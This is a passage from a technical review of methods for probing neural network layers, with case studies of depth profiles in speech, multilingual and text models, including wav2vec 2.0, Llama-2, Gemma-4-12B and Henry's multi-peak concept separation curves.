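Deleting one direction helps if there is only one culprit. Whitening deals with all of them at once. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ and applies a matrix $W$ chosen so that every direction ends up with a variance of one:

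$$\tilde h = W(h-\mu), \qquad W \Sigma W^{\top} = I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Wide directions shrink, narrow ones stretch, and distances then count each direction equally.

The effect can be large. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in open models that accept text, audio and images, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They used 375 samples, 25 for each of five emotions in each of the three media, and averaged the activations over all tokens of a sample. They assigned each sample to the emotion whose average was nearest. On raw activations, this method was right 24% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After whitening, it was right more than 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the raw scores could have concluded that the model hardly represents emotion.

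Averaging over tokens may have made the raw scores worse. If the first token has a massive activation, the average contains that activation divided by the number of tokens, so samples of different lengths end up far apart even if their emotional content is the same.

Whitening relies on an estimate of the covariance, which is unreliable when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Here there are 375 samples and 3,584 dimensions. With so few samples, a transform fitted on the test samples can make them look more separable than they are. Wang and colleagues fitted theirs on training activations and report five-fold cross-validated accuracies.

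Wide directions can also affect trained probes. Gradient descent learns along wide directions first, so a probe that stops training early may rely on whatever varies most. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested probes on data with misleading cues and measured accuracy on the group of examples where they did worst. Whitening helped more than rescaling each coordinate separately on two image benchmarks, but made no significant difference on a text benchmark. Penalising large probe weights can also distort the start of a curve. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, a stronger penalty visibly lowered the scores only in the earliest layers, where the concept was already weak.

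### A flat curve and a U-shaped curve from the same models

Some disagreements between curves are unrelated to large activations. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) discarded the magnitude of each coordinate and kept only its sign. They gave four open models of up to 32 billion parameters single words and word pieces without any surrounding text.

One of their measures starts from labelled concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, 175 in all. For each coordinate, let $p^+$ be the share of the concept's tokens with a positive sign there, and $p^-$ the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

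$$\tfrac12\big(1 + |p^+ - p^-|\big),$$

which is 0.5 if the sign is useless and 1 if it separates the concept perfectly. They took the best coordinate for each concept and averaged over concepts. The result stayed between 0.848 and 0.915 at every layer of every model.

Their other measure finds concepts without using concept labels. It starts from a fixed set of seed tokens, finds the tokens whose sign patterns agree most with each seed, splits these neighbours into clusters, and keeps the clusters that pass a test against chance. In all four models, the number of concepts found this way followed a U-shape. It was high near the input, fell to a trough at 22% to 33% of relative depth, and recovered in later layers.

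The two results are compatible because decodability and clusterability differ. A single good coordinate is enough for a high labelled score, but label-free discovery requires a concept's tokens to resemble one another across many coordinates. The method ignores magnitudes, so massive activations can't have caused the trough merely by being large. The way the sign patterns group does change at that depth, but the concepts remain decodable throughout.

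### What the probe contributes

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that has little to do with the layer it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

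| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but memorised nearly everything. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units helped restrain it, while dropout, the usual method, didn't reliably help.

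For depth profiles, the comparison between layers matters more. Accuracy falls slightly from layer 1 to layer 2, while selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. In that case, accuracy falls slightly because word identity fades, and the fall doesn't show whether grammar has faded.

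*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out, however, that selectivity does not measure the probe alone, because a layer may itself encode what the control task requires. Its prompt-based probe got 74% of the random tags right and would have counted as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted using the activations, so a probe that must memorise the labels scores worse. Control tasks remain common, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy.

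Controls are most useful when researchers run them at every layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for sequence models trained on small formal tasks. On a task with two equally likely answers, mean control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes came close to 100%. If the control curve has a peak or dip, there is little reason to trust a similar one in the real curve.

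### Small samples and many layers

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run thousands of tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reported a similar result in a BERT model with random weights. Using 300 film-review sentences, the paper compared sentiment with the main directions of variation at each layer and found nominally significant correlations, which would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. A simple probe was also more accurate than one might expect on a network that had learned nothing. Probe results can be harder to dismiss, and the paper recommends comparing them with results from a randomised network as well as with chance.

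Sampling error can also produce peaks and dips. If a probe's true accuracy is 80% at all 32 layers of a model and it is tested on 100 examples, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest score would be about 88% and the lowest about 72%, with many dips in between. Using the same test examples at every layer correlates the errors, which reduces the spread but doesn't eliminate it. With 2,500 test examples, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

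Separation scores have sampling error too. For two classes of $n$ independent examples that don't differ, the score comes out near $\sqrt{2/n}$ instead of zero, which is 0.28 for 25 examples per class and 0.09 for 250. With 250 examples per class, the standard error at layers 10 and 12 of the three-layer model would be about 0.015, more than twice the prominence floor of 0.006 in Henry's detector. The rule that merges regions with shallow valleys has a threshold of 0.036, so it protects better against sampling error.

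Picking the best of many candidates also raises the score expected by chance. Nalagatla and colleagues chose the best of thousands of coordinates for each concept, so they estimated chance by scoring random groups of 50 tokens the same way. The 95th percentile for these groups was 0.63 to 0.65, well above the 0.5 that a single useless coordinate would get. Networks with random weights scored about the same, at 0.60 to 0.68.

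Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, show how to report such curves more carefully. They probed Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, at 49 depths. They fixed the examples and training splits before looking at any layer, and trained a probe on shuffled labels at each depth as a control. Besides the single best layer, they report the earliest layer within one standard error of it and the range of layers that reach 95% of the best score. They advise against reading much into isolated points in the deep layers for pitch and loudness, because some control scores there fell sharply even though the labels were random.

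### The wrong token or the wrong property

A profile taken at one token can dip because the concept has become easier to read at another token. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) scored individual tokens in texts and images that contain a concept. As depth increased, the highest-scoring tokens stood out more from tokens without the concept, but many tokens that belonged to the concept gained little. The token chosen for the profile may be one of these. Related concepts can also be easiest to read at different tokens, as harmfulness and refusal are.

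Labels can cause a similar error when they match a simpler property that the probe then detects. Nalagatla and colleagues built a detector for harmful prompts from a few words about weapons and violence. On eight models, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.93 to 0.99 (0.5 is guessing) within the first 12% of depth. When the harmless prompts also had violent wording, such as a request to "kill a runaway process", the detector scored 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of the models, and only reached that score by 19% of depth. Part of the very early peak therefore came from vocabulary. Henry suspects the same of early peaks for credibility, though a direct comparison with the token embeddings did not confirm it.

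Rahul and colleagues faced this problem with word beginnings, which usually coincide with a change of sound. Besides the ordinary test, they trained probes to tell word beginnings from sound changes inside words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting a sound change.

A probe can also score well by detecting only a state's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so the probes could have relied on position alone. To test this, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

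### A checklist for published depth profiles

1. Does the score use total variance or raw distances? If so, look for a version with the widest direction removed or the activations whitened, and for a fresh linear probe at every layer.
2. In a separation curve, did the distance between the class averages shrink, or did only the spread grow?
3. Is there a control with random labels at every layer, and a comparison with an untrained network?
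4. How many test examples are there, and is the dip larger than the error bars? The examples and splits should be the same at every layer.
5. Does the study give a range of near-best layers, and does the number of peaks survive a change in the detection settings?
6. Does the dip persist at other token positions?
7. Do the negative examples share the wording, length and position of the positive ones?
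8. Does a second instrument agree? A non-linear probe can recover what a linear one misses, and a trained probe can check the logit lens, which overestimates some middle layers in Llama models.

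## Speech and text models whose layers move away from the input and back

Training a model to fill gaps in its input may cause it to lose local detail in its middle layers and regain it near the end. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 is trained this way on recordings without transcripts. Its convolutional first layers turn the raw waveform into a sequence of vectors, each covering about 25 milliseconds of sound. Training hides some stretches of this sequence, and the transformer layers that follow must pick out the true content of each gap from a set of distractors.

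*Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes localized representations, which depend on only a short part of the input, from contextualized ones, which depend on a span of at least several speech sounds. The content of a masked gap in wav2vec 2.0 is localized, but the model can only predict it from the sounds and words on either side. One would therefore expect the middle layers to gather context and the last layers to turn it back into detail about a single moment. A measure of local detail, plotted by layer, would then dip in the middle.

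### The dip in wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues tested this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how well linear combinations of one set of numbers match linear combinations of another. For a layer's activations $X$ and a comparison set $Y$, it first finds the best-matching pair of directions,

$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,\,w}\ \operatorname{corr}(v^{\top}X,\; w^{\top}Y),$$

and then looks for further pairs whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of the correlations, with a maximum of 1.

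Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer with the local features that enter the first one. The similarity fell through the middle layers and rose again in the later ones, except in the last two. They call this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it.

They also measured what the layers contain. The clearest results come from a 24-layer model that had learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks:

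| Property | How they measured it | Layers with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds (phones) | Clusters compared with 39 phone labels | 11 and 18/19, with a dip between them |
| Word identity | Clusters compared with 500 word labels | 12 to 18, without a dip |
| Word meaning | CCA with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text | 14 to 16 |

The phonetic dip is at layers 13 to 17, where word identity is easiest to recover. The phone scores typically varied by less than 0.07 across four samples of recordings, on a scale with a maximum of 3.6.

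The dip doesn't appear in every version of the model. A 12-layer version trained on 960 hours of speech had a single phonetic peak around layers 6 and 7. A 24-layer version trained on the same 960 hours had no dip either, so Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the larger training set rather than the model's size. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one trained model of each kind, and two training runs can differ for other reasons.

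Other studies of 12-layer models mostly find one main peak followed by a late fall. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examined consonants that speakers of African American English leave out, and found that probe accuracy peaked around layer 9 and dropped sharply after layer 10. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), linear probes for word identity were best at layers 7 and 8, with more than 90% accuracy. The peak stayed there after the study removed most of the linearly readable phoneme information.

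### Where the phonetic detail goes

Pasad and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from "de-localization". Their vector for a phone averages the activations over the middle third of that phone, so it misses any phonetic information that attention has moved to other positions. They did not measure where the information went.

One of their own results suggests that the dip can't be explained by detail moving only a short distance. The dip also appears when they compare word vectors with embeddings that reflect how whole words sound. They averaged over every frame of the word for this comparison, so detail that had only moved from one sound to the next within the word would still be in the average. The detail must have moved further or changed form. A change of form is plausible because these layers are good at identifying words. A vector that identifies the word "agree" also determines its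 sounds in principle, but a linear comparison may not be able to extract them.

The dip may also depend on how it is measured. *Speech Sequence Embeddings using Nearest Neighbors Contrastive Learning* (2022) used a test called ABX, which estimates how often two recordings from the same category (such as "aba") are closer together than two from different categories (such as "aba" and "apa"). The best layer of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had index 15, in the middle of the reported dip. *Normalization through Fine-tuning* (2025) cites an earlier study of phoneme recognition in which layers 15 to 19 did best and the first ten did very poorly.

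These findings conflict with the dip only if they come from the version trained on 60,000 hours, since the other 24-layer version has no dip. Even then, the tests use different information. An ABX item spans three sounds, so it can still include detail that has moved to a neighbouring sound. A trained recogniser can use a weak signal that has little effect on clusters.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compares measures more directly by applying several of them to the same models and phone labels. For the 12-layer version of data2vec, another speech model, CCA gave two phonetic peaks, while clustering gave one peak at layer 4, followed by a steady decline. A linear classifier stayed accurate through the middle and late layers. The number of peaks in a phonetic profile can therefore depend on the measure alone.

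Pitch provides better evidence that trained probes can detect this kind of fall and recovery. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained small non-linear probes to predict a voice's pitch in hertz at each layer of two 12-layer models. In both models, the probes' accuracy fell and then rose again across the layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the probes explained about 92% of the variance in the lowest layers and 68% to 77% in the middle ones. In HuBERT, a similar model with different training targets, the minimum was about 69%, at layer 8.

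The middle layers still carried some information about pitch. When the probes only had to classify a speaker's pitch as high or low for that speaker, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) stayed between about 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer of both models. This is consistent with the layers keeping pitch relative to the speaker's usual range while the exact frequency becomes harder to read.

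### Changing the training target

If the training task causes the return to the input, training on a different task should weaken or remove it. Pasad and colleagues examined versions of wav2vec 2.0 that were fine-tuned for speech recognition, learning to output written characters from between 10 minutes and 960 hours of transcribed speech. After fine-tuning, the later layers moved further away from the input instead of back towards it, and the top layers had changed most. In layers 19 to 24 of the large model, word identity became easier to recover, but phone identity didn't always.

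If the top layers had specialised in reconstructing the input, they would be a poor starting point for speech recognition. Pasad and colleagues tested this by resetting up to three of the top layers of the 12-layer model to random values before fine-tuning. With 10 minutes of transcribed speech, this reduced the share of misrecognised words on clean recordings from 49.0% to 44.1%. With 10 hours, the share fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%. The top layers' pretrained weights were a worse starting point than random values, at least when there was little transcribed speech for fine-tuning.

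Models with other training targets differ in the expected way. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared eleven models, and Pasad's 2025 thesis extended the comparison:

- wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR-53 learn to recover local features, and they return most clearly towards the input.
- HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict which cluster a hidden stretch belongs to, and the clusters come from a middle layer of an earlier model. They return less, and their phonetic information is strongest in the final layers.
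- data2vec learns to predict an average of several of the top layers. It returns towards the input but moves away again in its deepest layers.
- Whisper learns to transcribe speech from recordings paired with text. Its encoder moves steadily away from the input. Word identity gets easier to recover all the way to the last layer, while phonetic content peaks in the middle and declines slightly.

In networks with random weights, the representations changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern.

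These models also differ in their data and other aspects of training. FaST-VGS and FaST-VGS+ are closer to a controlled comparison. FaST-VGS learns to match speech with images, and FaST-VGS+ adds the gap-filling task of wav2vec 2.0. In the thesis, only FaST-VGS+ returns to its input. But the 2022 comparison also described the return in FaST-VGS and found no clear reason for it, which weakens the evidence that the gap-filling task causes the return.

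Tanibata and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether training targets affect where a concept peaks. They trained HuBERT from scratch twice on the same task. The target clusters came from standard acoustic features in the first run and from the first model's sixth layer in the second. After 250,000 updates in each run, phoneme identity was easiest to read at layer 5 in the first model and at layer 9 in the second. A linear probe gave the same two layers. Since the task and the number of updates were equal, the change of targets is the likely cause of the shift. Neither model's phonetic profile had a pronounced second peak.

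### An audio language model that does not return

Gemma-4-12B has no separate speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into pieces of 40 milliseconds, maps each one linearly into the space of its token embeddings, and processes the result with the same 48 layers that it uses for text. Rahul and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations for several properties of recorded sentences:

| Property | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
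|---|---|---|---|
| Phone identity (F1) | 0.65 at layer 11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Speaker identity (accuracy) | 99.7% at layer 6 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Pitch (share of variance explained) | 0.93 at layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The score for phone identity was only 0.04 in the embeddings, peaked at layer 11 and then fell without recovering. At the last layer it was still slightly above the score of the control with shuffled labels, which was about 0.015. The speaker became almost impossible to identify in the second half of the network, but a broader property of the voice, the speaker's gender, could still be read at the last layer with an F1 score of 0.998.

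The lack of a return fits the explanation from training targets, because there is no obvious reason for a model that produces text to reconstruct its audio input. But Gemma-4-12B is also much larger than the speech models above and differs from them in architecture and data. Rahul and colleagues used only one corpus, of clean read speech. They also used only linear probes, so the profile doesn't show whether the later layers lose phone identity or encode it in a form these probes can't detect.

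### Masked words that come back

Before the speech studies, Voita and colleagues had found a similar contrast in text, in the experiment described in the first section. Information about token identity faded steadily in the next-word model but returned in the top two layers of the masked model, which fills in hidden words. A third model, also with six layers and trained on the same sentences, translated between languages. Its encoder lost much less of this information, probably because the part of the model that writes the translation still depends on it.

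Those estimates came from clusters, so Voita and colleagues checked them using nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words the model might confuse with it, such as "are" and "was" for "is". At each layer, they measured how often an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. The curves looked much the same as before, including the recovery in the masked model.

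But the information that returns may be about the token the model predicts rather than the token it was given. When a masked model processes ordinary text, the input token and the correct output token are the same, so information about one rises whenever information about the other does. Voita and colleagues separated the two by looking only at positions where they had replaced the original word with a random one. At those positions, information about the random input word fell with depth, while information about the original word rose. The recovery in ordinary text therefore seems to be mostly a prediction, made with the help of the surrounding words, that happens to match the input.

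In the masked model, neighboring words became more important to a token's representation up to the second layer, and less important after that. Grammatical category also mattered less in the higher layers. As the model got closer to predicting a specific word, its vectors held less readable information about that word's context.

Something similar may explain the odd behavior of the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. Most profiles are measured on complete recordings, but the model was trained to fill gaps. When Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the recordings and measured only those parts, phonetic and word information rose in the last two layers and fell in all the others. The last two layers also no longer broke with the trend in the CCA curves. A profile from complete recordings therefore understates what these two layers contain when the model does the task it was trained for.

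### The language of a prompt

Many researchers give a similar account of multilingual models, in which the first and last layers are closely tied to a particular language and the middle layers work with meanings that languages share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) traces the idea to translation models, where earlier work found that languages mix in the middle layers and separate again near the output.

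*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama-2 models use English internally when they translate between other languages. Llama-2 is a family of open models whose training text was about 90% English. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent, such as "flower".

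In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only repeated a Chinese word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's from the start.

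Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a space closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so the logit lens picks the English word. They do not conclude that the model translates into English first. They avoided the tuned lens because its training would have made it map the English-like states to the final Chinese answer.

The effect is stronger in some models than in others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the logit lens to longer texts and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in earlier layers. Of the models compared, Gemma-2-27b showed the English equivalent most often, and the more multilingual Aya-23-35B showed it less often. *LangFIR* (2026) cites an experiment by Dumas and colleagues (2025) that doesn't depend on reading words out of the layers. They copied activations from one run of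 a model into another run and found that the language of an answer can be separated from the concept it expresses.

None of this shows that the middle layers lose track of the language. The logit lens shows which word a layer favours, and a layer that favours "flower" may still record that the answer should be in Chinese. Probes for the language itself find little or no dip:

- *CLaS-Bench* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The average vectors of different languages became steadily less similar with depth and were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32.
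- Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to tell about 200 languages apart at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 at every other layer, with no recovery near the output. 

Martins and Dunn also compared versions of the same parliamentary speeches in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% or 99% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. If a middle layer represented only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would instead lie close together. The three languages overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at layer 16.

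Martins and Dunn also tested sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. When they put a clearly French sentence in front of one, the vectors of the ambiguous sentence moved towards French. This shift was much larger in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, even though a classifier can identify the language in every layer.

This evidence comes from one small model, and averaging over all the tokens of a sentence makes the language easier to identify, because the words themselves reveal it. Still, the evidence fits a weaker version of the usual account, in which language explains less of the difference between vectors in the middle layers but can be identified at every layer.

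### Early features that return at the last layer

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a fall and recovery in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 36 layers. Their instrument was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few learned features. An encoder matrix $E$ turns the vector $x$ into a list of feature values, the autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder matrix $D$ rebuilds the vector:

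$$z = Ex, \qquad \tilde z = \operatorname{top}_k(z), \qquad \hat x = D\tilde z.$$

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to respond to something a person can recognise, such as legal questions or arithmetic.

Sawmya and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of selected layers at the last token of about 26,000 exam questions, then applied each autoencoder to the other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers, much less active through the middle of the network, and partly returned near the end, most clearly at the final layer. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around those layers. Among features for individual school subjects, those for history and business disappeared after the third layer and came back sharply at the last.

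They suggest that the first and last layers both deal with specific tokens, while the middle layers process more general content. This is plausible, since the model must output a token. Pythia predicts the next token, so, as in the masked models, the output token can differ from the input token.

But an autoencoder carried from layer 2 to layer 20 has the same weakness as a carried probe. The history feature may stop activating only because the model now represents history along another direction. It may then return at the last layer only because the directions there are again similar to the early ones. The same study gives this reading some support, because the overall activations at layers 4 to 35 resembled one another but differed clearly from those at the first three layers and the last.

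A second difficulty is that the sparse autoencoder had only 512 features for vectors with 5,120 entries, and only one feature could be active for each question. Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the vector has entries, with several active at a time. This one works much like a clustering algorithm that assigns each question to one group. If a few coordinates dominate all the vectors at a layer, most questions may activate the same few features, and the others will seem to vanish. Belrose and colleagues found two such coordinates in this model, from about layer 5 onwards. Training a new linear probe for each subject at every layer would show whether the subjects themselves become harder to read from the middle layers.

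## Language models in which one concept has several separation peaks

Early features returned at the end of Pythia-12B, but this result comes from a single model and an unusual autoencoder. Henry looked for falls and recoveries more systematically by measuring the separation of seven concepts at every layer of 35 open language models, from eight families and with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence, each with 250 contrasting pairs of texts. The second version of the study, from August 2026, reports that a concept has on average 2.2 regions in a model, each around one separation peak.

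In the companion paper *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry applied the same detector to 17 concepts in 29 base models (models without extra training to follow instructions). Of the 493 concept-model pairs, 113 had one region, 225 had two, 108 had three, and 47 had four to seven. By this count, 77% of the profiles contain at least one dip.

### Three peaks for causation in OPT-2.7B

OPT-2.7B is an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Its separation curve for causation has three peaks:

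| Peak | Relative depth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3% | 0.04 |
| Layer 4 | 12% | 0.87 |
| Layer 23 | 72% | 0.30 |

The score measures how much a peak stands out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the mean separation over all layers, $C$ is coherence (the share of variance along the widest direction), $\bar C$ is its mean, and "width" is how many of the model's $N$ layers the region covers. If a peak rises above the neighbouring valley by half the mean separation, has average coherence and covers 8 of 32 layers, its score is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Henry calls regions above 0.5 "major" and those below 0.05 "gentle". Ablating some high-scoring early regions had almost no effect in Henry's experiments, so a high score doesn't mean that the model relies on the region.

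Separation has a long dip between layers 4 and 23, but some or all of it may come from how separation is measured. Coherence peaks near the bottom of the dip, at about 25% of depth, and is already declining by layer 23. Henry presents this as an example of two measures that move independently. But coherence can also be high while separation is low because a wide direction unrelated to the concept is lowering the separation score, as in the three-layer example. Recomputing the curve without the widest direction would show how much of the dip remains.

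A second reason for caution is that the separation curve is built on class averages, which miss some of what a linear probe can read about causation. In six models, including OPT-2.7B, Henry compared logistic regression with the difference of class averages on held-out texts, using the same layer for both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.998 on average and the difference of averages scored 0.965. Most of the gap came from a few concepts, including causation, for which logistic regression did at least as well as its overall average while the difference of averages fell behind. The experiment didn't cover the layers in the valley, so logistic regression could still fail there.

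The same concept can have a very different profile in another model. In GPT-2-XL, causation has a single region that spans all 48 layers and peaks at layer 25. The first version of the study also reported a peak near layer 13, but that peak no longer passed the detector after Henry rebuilt the set of texts.

### How stable the peak counts are

Other peaks were lost too. The average fell from 3.4 regions per concept and model in the first version to 2.2 in the second, which uses the rebuilt texts. The main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45. The average of 2.2 is therefore best treated as the result of one detector on one collection of texts.

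The detector's low prominence floor also lets in peaks smaller than the sampling error, and the rule that merges regions with shallow valleys removes only some of them. Henry defends the floor on the grounds that ablation at the gentle regions usually has an effect, but this evidence is partly circular because it compares layers chosen for high separation with layers chosen for low separation. Henry's third paper re-evaluates the framework on 28 base models but checks the gentle regions against a permutation test in only five of them.

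*Geometric Evolution Maps* tests stability more directly. For 134 combinations of concept and model, Henry split the text pairs into two halves and ran the detector on each. The halves agreed on the layer right after the region in only 55% of cases, so the exact position of a valley is uncertain even when the model, the concept and the source of the texts stay the same.

The location of the peaks also depends on the texts used to measure them. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the pairs for the original seven concepts, so the profiles show how other models separate Claude's examples of credibility or certainty. When Henry repeated the analysis on four models with pairs that several language models had agreed on, the peaks moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. Human raters later judged 180 of these newer pairs and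 found 66% clean. They found none of the ten rated pairs for moral valence clean. The negative examples in those pairs described immoral acts instead of morally neutral ones, so the resulting curve measures the separation between good and bad, not between moral and morally neutral content.

Henry is the only author of all three papers and designed the detector partly on the same models later used to test it. The second version confirms none of the seven predictions published before the main analysis. Henry reports these failures in detail, has released the code and activations, and writes that an independent replication would carry more weight. The finding that many separation curves have more than one peak depends on the detector's thresholds but not on the failed predictions. Large valleys should still be detected at most reasonable settings. In the Qwen 2.5 models, for example, the valleys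 are 26% to 36% deep, far beyond the 3% at which the detector merges two regions. The peaks in Gemma 2 are much subtler, and a detector with a floor of 10% misses them.

### One feature or several

If a concept has two peaks, the model may have computed it once and carried it along, or it may have built two different features that both separate the same texts. To find out, Henry compared the concept direction at the shallow peak with the direction at the deep peak. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. Two random directions in spaces of this size have a cosine of about 0.02, so the directions at the two peaks are related but far from identical. Estimation noise is again too small to explain the difference between the two directions.

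These figures come from 34 of the 245 possible combinations of concept and model. Some concepts are represented by few models, with only four for credibility. Sentiment is absent because none of its profiles had several peaks in this comparison. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, which uses the newer texts, reports three regions for sentiment in Pythia-6.9B.

The low cosines may mean that the peaks belong to distinct features, or that a single direction turns gradually from layer to layer. A small turn at each layer is enough to produce them. If a direction turns by 4 degrees at every layer, always the same way, neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.998 and look almost the same. Between layers 4 and 23, however, the direction turns by 76 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.24, which is well inside the range Henry found.

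The model could also produce these cosines by adding a second feature while keeping the first. Since layers add to the residual stream, the difference between the classes at the deep peak may be the old difference plus a new one at right angles to it. A cosine of 0.41 would then mean that the new part is 2.2 times as long as the old part, and a cosine of 0.12 that it is 8.3 times as long. Such ratios are plausible because activation vectors grow with depth in many models. A probe trained at the shallow peak might then still work at the deep one, even though the average direction has changed almost completely.

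In the first version of the study, Henry favoured the view that the peaks reflect distinct features. He compared the concept's directions at all pairs of layers and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar directions. In some models, the cosine between the directions at adjacent layers dropped as low as 0.35 at the valley between two peaks, which Henry described as an abrupt "phase transition" between two ways of encoding the concept. A later check found that the valleys and the sharpest changes in direction occur at the same layers no more reliably than in shuffled data. Henry withdrew the claim in the second version and left the question open.

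The directions don't turn smoothly, though. In the larger set of 493 combinations, the biggest change at a single layer had an average cosine of 0.62, which is a turn of about 52 degrees. These jumps don't mark the boundaries between peaks, so the results fit neither a steady rotation nor a clean switch from one feature to another at the valley.

Averaging over many texts may also hide differences between them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) argues against treating a concept as a fixed geometric object and describes it as a cloud of points that the surrounding context moves. The paper studies context rather than depth, but it bears on Henry's method. If context moves some texts more than others at a given layer, the difference between the class averages can change direction even if no single feature does.

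Directions can also turn together across layers. Henry cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than any in Henry's set. They found that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts stays stable across depth, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. If the directions for joy, anger and fear all undergo the same rotation, the angles between them don't change. A comparison that follows one concept at a time would show the rotation but not the stable angles.

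### Whether early peaks are about words

One of Henry's seven predictions was that shallow peaks reflect vocabulary and deep peaks reflect meaning. Texts about credibility contain words such as "reliable" and "dubious", which a model could detect in its first layers, while a judgement that depends on the whole passage would need more processing.

Henry tested the hypothesis by measuring the cosine between the direction at each peak and the embeddings of words associated with the concept. Under the hypothesis, the shallow direction should be closer to the words, but the cosine was about 0.02 at both peaks, which is what random directions would give. A paired test over the 34 combinations found no difference between the peaks (p = 0.82).

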